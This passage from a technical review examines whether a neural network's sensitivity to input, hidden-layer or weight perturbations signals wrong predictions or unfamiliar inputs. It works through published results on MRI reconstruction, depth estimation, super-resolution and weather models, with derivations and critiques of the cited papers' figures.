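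L_y s + 2(L_f + L_y)r.

As the training set grows, r shrinks toward zero and only the true slope remains.

This limit is weaker at short distances. With L_y = 3, L_f = 10 and r = 0.01, the model's average slope between two inputs a distance of 1 apart is at most 3.26. For inputs only 0.01 apart, the same formula allows a slope of 29, which adds no restriction because L_f already limits the slope to 10. A noise test with small σ measures this short-range slope, so it can pick up wiggles between training points that have little effect on the error. Collecting more data shrinks r slowly when the inputs vary in many directions. With ten such directions, halving r requires about a thousand times as much data. Outside the training distribution, r does not shrink, and the model's slope may be unrelated to the true one.

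### Comparing models and comparing inputs

Research on sensitivity and error has tested two claims. The between-model claim is that, among models trained for the same task, less sensitive models have smaller errors on average. The within-model claim is that a single model has larger errors at inputs where it is more sensitive. Using sensitivity to warn about an individual prediction relies on the within-model claim.

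The between-model and within-model claims can each hold without the other. Suppose model A has sensitivities of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at three inputs and errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Model B has sensitivities of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 and errors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Model A is less sensitive and more accurate, which fits the between-model claim. Yet within each model, error falls as sensitivity rises, so the rank correlation between them is −1.

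### Evidence from comparing models

Much of the early evidence concerns image classifiers. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on small images and, in most experiments, kept only those that classified every training image correctly. Networks with lower sensitivity, measured by the average Jacobian norm on test images, tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one choice, such as whether the training labels were correct or random, and found that choices that widened the accuracy gap also raised the sensitivity.

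Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, measured how input noise affects the raw scores before the softmax. For several kinds of convolutional network trained on 1,000 small photographs, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Among larger networks, with accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation between sensitivity and test loss was 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the Jacobian norm that Novak and colleagues used. In their one regression experiment, fully connected networks of different sizes predicted Boston house prices, and they report that sensitivity was also related to squared test error.

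One explanation for this relationship divides the expected squared error into bias, variance and label noise. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many retrained networks, and variance is how much those predictions differ from one another. A ReLU network without constant offsets satisfies f(x) = g·x, where g is its input gradient at x. If the d entries of g vary independently between retrained networks, with mean zero and variance v, the predictions at x have variance v‖x‖². Adding input noise of standard deviation σ changes a network's output, and the mean squared change is about dvσ². This change and the prediction variance are both proportional to v, so networks that respond strongly to noise should also differ more after retraining.

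This argument assumes that the weights behave like independent random numbers. Training does not ensure this, and Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude. The argument also covers only the variance, and sensitivity does not capture errors caused by bias, like those of the straight line fitted to y = x², or by noisy labels. Forouzesh and colleagues suggest that their measure could estimate uncertainty for new data as it arrives, but their experiments compare networks, which tests only the between-model claim.

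A newer experiment tests that claim in regression by deliberately changing the sensitivity. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, added a penalty to the training loss that limits how steep a ReLU network can become. They trained networks with and without the penalty on 500 noisy samples of known functions, repeating each of 24 settings 100 times. Knowing the functions also let them compare each network's steepest slope with the true function's. The table shows five of the settings.

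| True function | Inputs | Label noise | Test error × 1,000, without / with penalty | Steepest slope, without / with penalty | Steepest true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cosines | 1 | 0.4 | 11.0 / 11.3 | 34.3 / 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Nested cosines | 2 | 0.4 | 41.2 / 34.4 | 25.0 / 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Product of cosines | 2 | 0.1 | 14.1 / 12.6 | 33.0 / 15.1 | 6.3 |
| Sum of sines | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 9.2 / 4.1 | 3.6 |
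| Sum of sines | 2 | 0.3 | 7.8 / 7.2 | 4.5 / 2.3 | 3.6 |

The penalty reduced the steepest slope in all 24 settings, by about 31% to 75%, but its effect on accuracy depended on the number of inputs. The penalized networks had the lower average error in all 12 settings with two inputs, while the ordinary networks did better in 10 of the 12 settings with one input, usually by a small margin. In the table's first row, the ordinary networks' steepest slope is more than twice the penalized networks', yet the errors are nearly equal. One reason may be that a narrow spike between training points can determine the steepest slope while barely affecting the average error.

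In several two-input settings, the penalized networks were flatter than the true function but more accurate than the ordinary networks. Low sensitivity can therefore improve accuracy even when it is lower than the true function's sensitivity.

AI weather models, a larger example, predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead and then use that prediction as the next input. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared how quickly changes to the starting state grow in AI and physics-based models. Tiny changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but accurate AI models lack this rapid growth. The two kinds of model behave similarly when the changes are larger.

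Hassanzadeh and colleagues then compared versions of one system, Pangu-Weather, that advance the weather by different time steps. The 24-hour version responded weakly to tiny changes, and its forecasts stayed skillful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version's response was closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed skillful for only 2.0 days. This fits the between-model claim, even though Novak and colleagues had named weather forecasting as a task where their findings might not hold. However, the versions also differ in how many times they must run. A two-day forecast takes 48 runs of the 1-hour version and two of the 24-hour version, which gives the 1-hour version's errors more chances to build up.

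The researchers found the same pattern in a simple simulated system with slow and fast variables. In networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew at about one-eighth of the true system's rate. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step matched the true growth rate fairly well, but their forecast skill was worse by a factor of about seven. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that leaving out the fast, small-scale changes lets a network learn their average effect without reproducing their rapid error growth. An accurate weather model's weak response to tiny perturbations therefore doesn't reliably show how fast small errors grow in the real atmosphere.

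### Evidence from comparing inputs to one model

Novak and colleagues also measured how sensitivity changes with distance from the training data. They trained a 20-layer network on handwritten digits and tracked its Jacobian norm along an ellipse in input space that passed through three training images. The norm fell sharply near each image but stayed roughly constant along random ellipses, which almost certainly came nowhere near real images. The softmax alone could cause this drop, because its probabilities barely change when the network is confident. However, the path also crossed fewer kinks near the training images, and the softmax does not affect the number of kinks. This supports the idea that a network is smoother near its training data, although the experiment did not measure prediction error.

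The researchers plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss for individual test images. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Both results follow from their calculation that the Jacobian norm for the correct class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, so a confident mistake gets the same low value as a confident correct answer.

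This explanation does not apply to a plain regression network, which has no softmax. The calculation also assumes that the gradients of the raw scores have about the same length at every input. If that were true of a regression network's output, its input sensitivity would be about the same everywhere and could not identify unreliable predictions. Novak and colleagues saw a similar but noisier pattern in networks trained with squared loss, though the task was still image classification.

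### Brain scans and knee scans

Bhutto and colleagues tested the within-model claim on a regression network. Their main model, AUTOMAP, turns raw MRI scanner signals into an image. They trained it on 50,000 brain images and tested it on 5,000 other brain images from the same collection and 5,000 knee images. The knee images differed from the brain images in collection and scanner settings as well as anatomy.

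The researchers added noise at 5% of the input signals' standard deviation and computed two scores: the local Lipschitz ratio between a clean and a noisy run, and the variance of the output over four noisy inputs. They compared these scores with MC-dropout and an ensemble of five networks. For these two methods, they computed the ratio from the averaged outputs and the variance from the spread of reconstructions of the clean input.

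| Method | AUROC of the ratio | AUROC of the variance | Runs for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.77% | 99.94% | 4 |
| MC-dropout | 87.60% | 97.43% | 50 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.92% | 95.29% | 5 |

The abstract attributes the 99.94% to a "local Lipschitz-based metric", but that figure is for the variance, and the Lipschitz ratio reached 87.77%. Of the 25 million possible pairs of one knee image and one brain image, the variance was higher for the brain image in about 15,000, while the ratio was higher for it in about 3 million.

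The ratio did better at ranking errors among familiar images. On the brain images, its Spearman correlation with the mean absolute error was 0.8475 at 5% noise and fell gradually to 0.8088 at 20%. For two convolutional networks trained on brain images, the correlation was 0.7113 for the one that removes noise from MRI images and 0.7722 for the one that improves CT images made from too few X-ray views.

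The main MRI task is unusually favorable to the within-model claim. The researchers made the scanner signals by applying a Fourier transform to each image, so the correct reconstruction of a clean input is the inverse transform. That transform is linear, so its slope is the same at every input. Differences in sensitivity between clean images must therefore come from the network, and false alarms like those in the pH example can't occur. The correlation could be much lower in a task where the true slope varies between inputs.

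On the knee images, the correlation fell to 0.4362. Some of these images had a low ratio (below 0.6) but a high error (above 0.023). Bhutto and colleagues call them false positives because they count a low ratio as a positive result, but for an alarm that goes off at high ratios, they are misses. Misses are more dangerous than false alarms, and these make a threshold chosen on brain images unreliable for knees.

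The missed images were bright and filled the whole frame, unlike typical images from either test set. The researchers suggest adding such variation to the training data. A possible cause, which they did not test, is the tanh function used in parts of the network. Its slope falls from 1 at zero to 0.07 at an input of 2, so very strong signals could lower the network's sensitivity while distorting the image.

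### Whether the variance partly measured brightness

The ratio and the variance have surprisingly different AUROCs, since for small noise they should rank images almost identically. The variance is roughly proportional to σ²‖J‖_F² and the squared ratio to ‖J‖_F², so both depend only on ‖J‖_F if σ is the same for every image. Curvature may explain part of the gap. Random error may too, because the ratio came from a single noise draw, but averaging over thousands of pixels should have limited that error.

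The way the noise was scaled could explain the gap. Bhutto and colleagues set it as a percentage of the standard deviation of the input signals, but did not say whether they calculated that standard deviation for each image or for the whole data set. If each image had its own standard deviation s, then σ = 0.05s and the variance is proportional to s²‖J‖_F². Two images with the same Jacobian and standard deviations of 1 and 3 would then have the same Lipschitz ratio, but the variance would be nine times as large for the second because it received three times as much noise.

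Brighter images have stronger signals, so this scaling would raise the variance of the bright knee images that the ratio missed. The two collections also went through different preprocessing software, which could have added a difference in scale. Dropout and ensemble variances can depend on brightness even without input noise, because when networks' outputs grow with their inputs, the differences between those outputs grow too. Bhutto and colleagues observed that the uncertainty maps from both methods highlighted bright and strongly textured regions rather than the regions with large errors.

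A tester could check this explanation by computing the AUROC of s alone, which doesn't require the network, and the AUROC of the variance divided by s². If s alone separated brains from knees and the rescaled variance dropped to about 88%, most of the advantage over the ratio would have come from signal strength. Such a detector could still be useful in a hospital where unfamiliar scans are brighter. But it would miss a knee scan of ordinary brightness and could flag a bright brain scan that the network reconstructs well.

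## Transforming the input and adding noise inside the network

Mi and colleagues studied three alternatives to random input noise for perturbing a trained network's predictions: transforming the input, adding noise to a hidden layer, and applying dropout only at prediction time. They designed these methods for dense regression, where the output is an image with a number for every pixel. Each method makes K perturbed predictions Z₁, …, Z_K of the same pixel and uses their variance V as the score, computed with the same formula as in the input-noise test.

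### Flips and rotations

Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, so the correct depth map is mirrored too. A tester can use this to get several predictions for every pixel.

1. Choose K transformations T₁, …, T_K that can be undone, such as flips and quarter turns. Leaving the image unchanged counts as one of them.
2. Run the model on each transformed input T_k(x).
3. Undo the transformation on the output, which gives Z_k = T_k⁻¹(f(T_k(x))).
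4. Compute V at each pixel, and average over the pixels for a score for the whole image.

Transforming the input requires only black-box access. *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (2020) describes the simplest version, which flips the input once and uses |Z₁ − Z₂| as the score. With K = 2, V is half the square of that difference, so both scores rank pixels in the same order.

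A flip can change nearly every pixel value, so it isn't a small perturbation like the noise in the earlier tests. The true function has a known symmetry, so a flip changes the correct answer in a known way, which step 3 reverses. A perfect model therefore scores zero, even where the true function is steep and noise would cause false alarms, as in the pH example. If a model predicts 10 m for a pixel and 14 m for the same pixel after a flip, at least one prediction is off by 2 m or more.

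Agreement between the predictions for an image and its mirror image proves much less than disagreement does, because both predictions could be 10 m when the true depth is 30 m. Training on flipped copies of the images also pushes a network toward matching predictions, whether or not they are right. And many regression tasks have no such symmetry, such as those that use a patient's age and blood pressure as inputs.

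### Noise in a hidden layer

Adding noise inside the network requires gray-box access. The tester splits the network at a chosen layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the part up to that layer and g is the rest. The tester computes the activations a = h(x) once, draws K standard normal noise vectors ε_k, and runs g on each noisy copy to get Z_k = g(a + σε_k).

When σ is small, the variance of one output is about σ² times the squared length of its gradient with respect to a, just as for input noise it depends on the gradient with respect to the input. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) uses this kind of error propagation to replace sampling in networks trained with internal noise. The approximation is more accurate when the noise enters closer to the output.

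Adding noise to the last hidden layer is uninformative if the output layer is linear. The prediction is then w·a + b, where a is the vector of hidden activations, and adding independent noise of variance σ² to each activation gives the prediction a variance of σ²‖w‖² for every input. With w = (3, 4), the variance is 25σ² whether or not the input is familiar. The noise has to pass through at least one nonlinear layer for the score to differ between inputs.

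The score also depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no predictions, but noise of the same σ on that neuron then has a tenth of the effect on the output. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore rank inputs differently. As with inputs measured in metres or millimetres, a tester can scale the noise by each activation's standard deviation over familiar inputs, if such inputs are available.

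### Dropout only at prediction time

The dropout test also requires gray-box access. The tester again computes a = h(x), then multiplies each activation by a random factor that is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Scaling by 1/(1 − p) keeps the average activation unchanged. The tester then runs g on K such copies to get the predictions Z_k.

If g is linear with weights wᵢ, the expected variance is

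p/(1 − p) × [(w₁a₁)² + (w₂a₂)² + …].

For example, if three neurons contribute 3, −1 and 2 to a prediction of 4, the variance at p = 0.2 is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.9. At p = 0.01, it is 0.38. Because the formula contains only the products wᵢaᵢ, rescaling a neuron as above does not change the variance. The variance differs between inputs even at the last hidden layer. But it grows with the activations, so an image that doubles all of them quadruples V. Brightness could therefore raise the score, as it may have for the knee scans.

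*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) compared dropout applied only at prediction time with dropout also applied during training. On eight small tabular data sets, training with dropout made the small networks underfit, and the networks trained without it were more accurate on average. In a larger network that counts people in crowds, error grew exponentially over the range of dropout rates used for the tabular data, so Ledda and colleagues lowered the rates to between 0.001 and 0.01.

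Such low rates produce variances far smaller than the squared errors. The researchers correct this by multiplying every variance by one factor, the average ratio of squared error to variance on a labeled validation set. If two validation inputs have squared errors of 4 and 9 and variances of 0.01 and 0.03, the ratios are 400 and 300 and the factor is 350. This scaling brings the variances closer to the squared errors but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs by variance, so it can't improve AUROC or a rank correlation.

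### What a small variance implies about the error

Mi and colleagues justify using the variance with a bound on the error of a perturbed prediction. Let Z be a random perturbed prediction, Y the true value, and C = |E[Z] − Y| the distance between the average perturbed prediction and the truth. Then for any t greater than C,

P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ V[Z]/(t − C)².

The proof takes two steps. By the triangle inequality, |Z − Y| ≤ |Z − E[Z]| + C. An error of at least t therefore requires Z to be at least t − C away from its own mean, which gives

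P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ P(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ t − C).

Chebyshev's inequality states that a random variable is at least s away from its mean with probability at most V[Z]/s². Setting s = t − C completes the proof. (The version in the paper's appendix drops a "1 −" from an intermediate line, but the theorem is correct.)

With V[Z] = 0.04, C = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the bound is 0.04/0.4² = 0.25, so at most a quarter of the perturbed predictions are wrong by 0.5 or more. If instead C = 3 and V[Z] = 0.0001, the variance is 400 times smaller, but the bound doesn't apply at any t up to 3. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 99% of the perturbed predictions then lie within 0.1 of their mean, so their errors are between 2.9 and 3.1.

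The tester knows V[Z], at least approximately, but not C, which depends on the true answer. Weaker noise does not help, because as the noise shrinks to zero, V[Z] vanishes and C approaches |f(x) − Y|, the error of the original prediction. The bound then reduces to the trivial statement that this error is no larger than itself.

Mi and colleagues limit their methods to "tolerable" perturbations, which reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. This keeps the perturbation from adding much error, but any error in the original prediction remains in C. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) enforces a related condition by correcting the network after a hidden perturbation so that its outputs on a calibration set stay the same.

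The mean squared error of the perturbed predictions is V[Z] + C². The variance makes up 80% of this total in the example with C = 0.1, but only about 0.001% in the example with C = 3. A ranking by variance matches a ranking by error only if C tends to be large where V[Z] is large, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Correlations with error

Mi and colleagues tested the methods on super-resolution, which turns a small image into a larger, sharper one, and on estimating depth from a photograph. The table gives the correlation between an image's average uncertainty and its mean absolute error.

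| Network | Post-hoc tests | Methods that require training |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN, super-resolution | Transformations 0.93, hidden noise about 0.78 | Ensemble 0.69 |
| SRresnet, super-resolution | Hidden noise about 0.06 | Ensemble at most 0.05, trained error predictor 0.62 |
| Depth network, eight samples | Hidden noise 0.708, prediction-time dropout 0.677 | MC-dropout 0.471 |

For SRGAN and the depth network, perturbing an already trained model worked at least as well as the baselines that require training. For SRresnet, adding noise inside the network and using the ensemble both failed, and only the network trained to predict its own error did well.

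SRGAN and SRresnet have the same architecture, but SRGAN was also trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. This training leads it to add sharp textures where the small image doesn't determine the details. Variance and error may rise together because these textures shift under perturbation and also differ from the true pixels, though the correlations can't confirm this. A network trained only for pixel accuracy does better by producing a stable blur. Its error in textured areas is still large, but that error is part of C rather than V[Z].

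The super-resolution figures come from Set14, a test set of 14 photographs. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.78, and about 0.25 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.69. Fourteen images are too few to rank hidden noise above the ensemble. Mi and colleagues also reported results at each method's best settings, which no one could have chosen without labeled images. Picking the best of several results on so few images also tends to exaggerate the correlation.

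A score can also correlate well with error across whole images without locating the bad pixels. Photographs full of fine detail may have more variance and more error than photographs of clear sky, even if the variance is in the wrong places. The pixel-level correlations in Mi and colleagues' SRGAN experiments were only about 0.38 to 0.39. *BayesCap* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower values with SRGAN on the same 14 photographs: 0.07 for input noise, 0.04 for transformations such as rotation, and 0.08 for prediction-time dropout. Its own method, which trains a second network to predict the error from the first one's output, reached 0.42.

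The implementations differ in noise level and in where they apply dropout, so the gap may partly reflect tuning. Another result in the same paper looks like a copying error. Upadhyay and colleagues list the same six correlations, in the same order, for perturbation methods on a deblurring network and on SRGAN, although the two networks were tested on different sets of photographs.

### Later tests on depth models

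In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) tested post-hoc methods on five depth models. They removed the pixels with the highest uncertainty step by step and measured how much the error of the remaining pixels fell. The table converts their root-mean-square error results into a percentage of the best possible improvement, which comes from removing the pixels with the largest true error first. Removing pixels at random scores 0%, and a negative value is worse than random.

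| Model and training | One flip | Several input changes | Prediction-time dropout | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, road video | 13% | −6% | 75% | 84% |
| Monodepth2, road stereo pairs | 22% | −9% | −5% | 85% |
| MonoViT, road video | 9% | −27% | 44% | 78% |
| MonoViT, road stereo pairs | 17% | −27% | −60% | 78% |
| Monodepth2, indoor depth labels | 26% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Dropout is a useful guide to error for Monodepth2 trained on video, but slightly worse than random for the same design trained on stereo pairs. As with SRGAN and SRresnet, the way a network was trained can determine whether its sensitivity tracks its error. Dropout's usefulness also depends on the error measure. For the indoor model, it captures 42% of the possible improvement in root-mean-square error but none in relative error.

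In one indoor photograph, the largest depth errors were on garbage bags. Dropout marked that area as certain and assigned its highest uncertainty to a painting. Comparing the predictions for the original and flipped images did identify the bags.

The gradient method in the last column is Hornauer and colleagues' own. It computes the squared difference between the original prediction d and the flipped-back prediction d′, then works backward to find how this difference depends on the hidden activations a. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pixel is

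2(d − d′) × ∂d/∂a.

The score therefore multiplies disagreement under a flip by sensitivity to the hidden layer. It is zero if either factor is zero, so it also misses errors on which the two predictions agree. On the road models, it was far more reliable than the flip alone or dropout. With Monodepth2 on road images, it took 19 milliseconds, compared with 12 for the single flip and 53 for dropout with eight samples.

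### Detecting unfamiliar images

None of these correlations measures OOD detection, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) tested it on four depth models. One score was the average disagreement between the predictions for an image and its flipped copy, and another was the average MC-dropout variance. Dropout was active during training, so the results are only indirect evidence about dropout added afterward.

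| Depth model | Training images | OOD images | AUROC, one flip | AUROC, MC-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | German roads | Indoor scenes | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Monodepth2 | German roads | Indian roads | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Monodepth2 | German roads | Synthetic roads | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| MonoViT | German roads | Indoor scenes | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| MonoViT | German roads | Indian roads | 0.47 | 0.64 |
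| MonoViT | German roads | Synthetic roads | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Monodepth2 | Indoor scenes | Outdoor scenes | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Pixelformer | Indoor scenes | Outdoor scenes | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The flip detected indoor scenes well in the two road models but was close to chance on Indian roads. MC-dropout did worse than chance in two cases, so it usually assigned more uncertainty to familiar images than to OOD ones. One of those cases was Monodepth2 on the synthetic roads, where the model also made serious errors. Its average relative error rose from 0.09 to 0.31.

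Hornauer and colleagues trained an extra network to reconstruct the input image from the depth model's hidden features and used the reconstruction error as the score, getting AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.997. This method leaves the depth model unchanged but requires training images.

### Comparing hidden, input and weight noise

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, compared noise on the hidden activations with noise on the input and on the weights. They point out that input noise is a restricted form of hidden noise, because it can only change the activations in ways that a change of input could. For example, if a network's hidden layer copies the input twice, a₁ = a₂ = x, and its output is 11a₁ − 10a₂, the prediction is x. Input noise of variance σ² changes both copies together, so the prediction's variance is also σ². Independent noise of the same variance on each copy gives the prediction a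 variance of (121 + 100)σ² = 221σ².

Hidden noise can therefore reveal that a prediction depends on internal details that input noise never changes. It is less clear whether this improves a warning. In the example, the variance is 221σ² at every input, and it comes from differences between a₁ and a₂ that ordinary inputs never produce.

The experiments support hidden noise as a way to detect memorization. Ren and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with increasing shares of random labels. For each image, they measured the "escape noise", the smallest σ at which the classifier returned its original answer in at most half of the noisy runs. With hidden noise, the average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels grew, while input noise and weight noise showed no consistent trend. Individual images with a low escape noise also tended to be atypical and to have been memorized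 in training, though input noise showed similar patterns in prediction stability. The experiments did not cover regression or OOD detection.

Under strong noise, the classifiers' outputs stopped depending on the image. Ren and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with noise added after every activation layer. They write the final hidden activations as σv + r, where σ is the noise scale and v depends on the noise but not on the input. The size of r has a bound that does not depend on σ, so σv dominates as σ grows.

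The same argument applies to a regression network with a linear output w·a + b. Its perturbed prediction is σ(w·v) plus a bounded remainder, so as σ grows, V/σ² approaches the variance of w·v, which is the same for every input. A tester who increases the noise to get a clearer signal can therefore end up measuring only a property of the network. The tester can check for this by computing V/σ² for a few very different inputs at several noise levels. If the values for different inputs converge as σ rises, the noise is obscuring the differences between those inputs.

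## Testing predictions under random weight changes

A weight-noise test adds small random numbers to a model's weights and compares the original prediction with those of the altered copies. The copies may no longer fit the training data, because random noise isn't restricted to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat.

### Exceedance probability

The variance of the perturbed predictions can serve as a score, as it does for input noise. The exceedance probability is easier to interpret. It is the chance that random weight noise γ changes the prediction by at least a set amount α:

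p(x) = Pr(|f(x; θ + γ) − f(x; θ)| ≥ α), with γ ~ N(0, τ²I).

Each weight receives its own independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The user chooses α in the units of the prediction. For a model of house prices with α set to $10,000, p(x) is the chance that the noise changes the predicted price by $10,000 or more.

The tester estimates this probability by counting.

1. Choose α, the noise level τ and the number of draws K.
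2. Run the original model on x and record f(x; θ).
3. Draw a noise vector γ_k, add it to the weights and run the altered model on x. Do this K times, starting from the original weights each time.
4. Count the runs in which the prediction changed by at least α, and divide by K.

The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.05 and K = 100 it is 0.022, so estimates of 0.03 and 0.07 would both be common. Even if none of the 100 runs reaches α, the true probability could plausibly be as high as 0.03. As with input noise, the tester can reuse the same K draws for every input.

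For small τ there is also a formula. Let ∇_θ f be the weight gradient, the list of derivatives of the prediction with respect to each weight. The prediction then changes by about γ·∇_θ f. This is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ‖∇_θ f‖. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z gives

p(x) ≈ 2(1 − Φ(α/(τ‖∇_θ f‖))).

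Suppose α = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. At an input where the weight gradient has norm 5, the change in the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05, so α is two standard deviations and p is 0.046. At an input where the gradient has norm 20, α is half a standard deviation and p is 0.62.

The formula for the exceedance probability and the variance, which is about τ²‖∇_θ f‖², both increase with the gradient norm. As long as the approximation holds, the two scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and Spearman correlation. The exceedance probability is easier to explain to a user but does not improve detection.

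Rankings by variance and by exceedance probability can differ when the noise pushes a prediction across a kink. Suppose one prediction jumps by 10 in 1% of draws and otherwise doesn't change, while another changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The first has about four times the variance, but with α = 0.5 its exceedance probability is 0.01, compared with 0.32 for the second.

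### Scores stuck at 0 or 1

Only the ratio of α to τ matters in the formula, and a bad ratio makes the score useless. In the table, α stays at 0.1 and τ varies for the two inputs above.

| Noise level τ | p at gradient norm 5 | p at gradient norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.996 |

With 100 draws, a tester would almost certainly count zero for both inputs at τ = 0.001, and about 98 and 100 at τ = 1. The two counts are nearly equal at each value of τ, although one input's gradient is four times as long as the other's. The linear approximation may well fail at τ = 1, but that wouldn't make the score any better at distinguishing the inputs.

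A tester with some familiar inputs can choose α based on the application, then set τ to about α divided by twice the inputs' median gradient norm. This gives the median familiar input a probability of about 0.05. Without familiar inputs, it is safer to rank by the variance, which has no upper limit and does not fall to exactly zero just because no draw reached α.

### Penalizing a whole model's sensitivity

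A measure closely related to the exceedance probability comes from offline optimization, which searches for a good design, such as a new material, using only past experiments. The usual approach fits a model to those experiments and then searches for the design with the highest prediction. This search tends to end at inputs unlike the training data, where the model may greatly overestimate a design's quality. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, attribute such errors to predictions that are sensitive to small weight changes. Their method, BOSS, trains the model to reduce this sensitivity.

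They define the (α, ω)-sensitivity of a model as

S(α, ω) = Pr(|mean of f(x; θ + γ) − mean of f(x; θ)| ≥ α),

where both means run over all the training inputs and ω stands for the mean and standard deviation of the noise γ. Because the averaging comes before the absolute value, changes in opposite directions cancel. Consider the model f(x) = wx with training inputs −10 and 10. Its mean prediction is 0 for every w, so S is 0 for any α above zero. Yet at x = 10, with α = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the pointwise exceedance probability is 0.32.

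S therefore describes a model and its training set, and does not score new inputs. A high value implies that some training predictions are sensitive, because a mean cannot change by more than the largest individual change, but some may be sensitive even when S is low.

During training, BOSS adds S to the loss with a weight λ, using the worst noise distribution within set limits:

minimize over θ: training loss + λ × (maximum over ω of S(α, ω)).

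This is a minimax problem, in which one search changes the model to lower S while another changes the noise to raise it. Without limits on ω, the noise search could make the noise large enough to push S to 1. Dao and colleagues keep the noise's mean between −0.001 and 0.001 and its standard deviation between 0.00001 and 0.01, with α = 0.1.

Gradient-based training can't use S directly. For any particular noise vector the change either reaches α or doesn't, and a tiny change of weights usually leaves that outcome as it was. The researchers therefore replace S with an upper bound. If A is the size of the change in the mean prediction, then

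Pr(A ≥ α) ≤ E[min(1, (A/α)²)].

When A is at least α, the expression inside the expectation is 1. When A is smaller, it contributes 0 to the left side, but the expression on the right is still positive and decreases smoothly as A decreases, so training can reduce it. The bound can be loose: if the change is normally distributed with standard deviation α/2, the probability is 0.046 and the bound is 0.23. In the experiments, the average gap was about 5%.

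Each round of training then has four steps.

1. Draw 100 noise vectors from the current noise distribution.
2. Use the gradient of the mean prediction to estimate which of them change it by more than α.
3. Fit a very small neural network that predicts this outcome from the noise vector, and use its gradient to move ω toward higher sensitivity.
4. Change the model's weights to reduce the training loss plus λ times the upper bound.

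Dao and colleagues tested the penalty on Design-Bench, a set of tasks that includes designing DNA sequences, drug-like molecules, superconductors and the bodies of simulated robots. They added it to 11 existing optimizers on six tasks. The score of the best proposed design rose in 56 of the 66 combinations, fell in three and stayed the same in seven. They report an average gain of 2.08 points, where a point is 0.01 of the normalized score.

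The individual results show that this average covers only the 56 improved cases. Over all 66 cases, the mean gain is about 1.75 points and the median is 0.8. About a quarter of the total gain comes from a single case, in which one optimizer's score on a DNA task rose from 0.664 to 0.964. The penalty helped the best design more reliably than the rest. At the 75th percentile of the 128 designs proposed in each run, the score improved in 24 cases and fell in 20.

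The Design-Bench experiments test a regularizer, a training penalty that favors some models over others. Nobody ranked individual predictions by their sensitivity and checked which ones were wrong, so the experiments don't show whether sensitivity can warn of a wrong prediction. The nearest evidence on prediction error supports the claim about differences between models. In the two DNA tasks, models trained with the penalty had smaller errors on sequences with higher values than those in the training set.

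### Equal sensitivity on training and test data

Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, studied the mean squared change in predictions under weight noise. Squaring each change before averaging prevents the cancellation that occurs in BOSS. For small independent noise, this average is about τ² times the mean squared norm of the weight gradient.

Arpit proved that in very wide networks the average is nearly the same on training inputs as on new inputs from the same distribution, regardless of how well the network generalizes. The two values were also close in 324 experiments on synthetic data, even for networks with a single neuron per layer. So a network that has memorized its training set can be far less accurate on new inputs without being more sensitive on them.

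This helps with OOD detection, since ordinary new inputs should not raise an alarm. It also makes weight sensitivity less useful for finding errors, because overfitting on familiar kinds of input does not show up in the average sensitivity. Sensitivity could still differ between individual inputs in ways that help find errors, but the average can't show this.

Across models, Arpit found that higher weight sensitivity went with higher test error when the training loss was low. The relationship was typically reversed when the training loss was high, where a model that has learned little can be insensitive to weight changes and still inaccurate.

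### The same function with different weights

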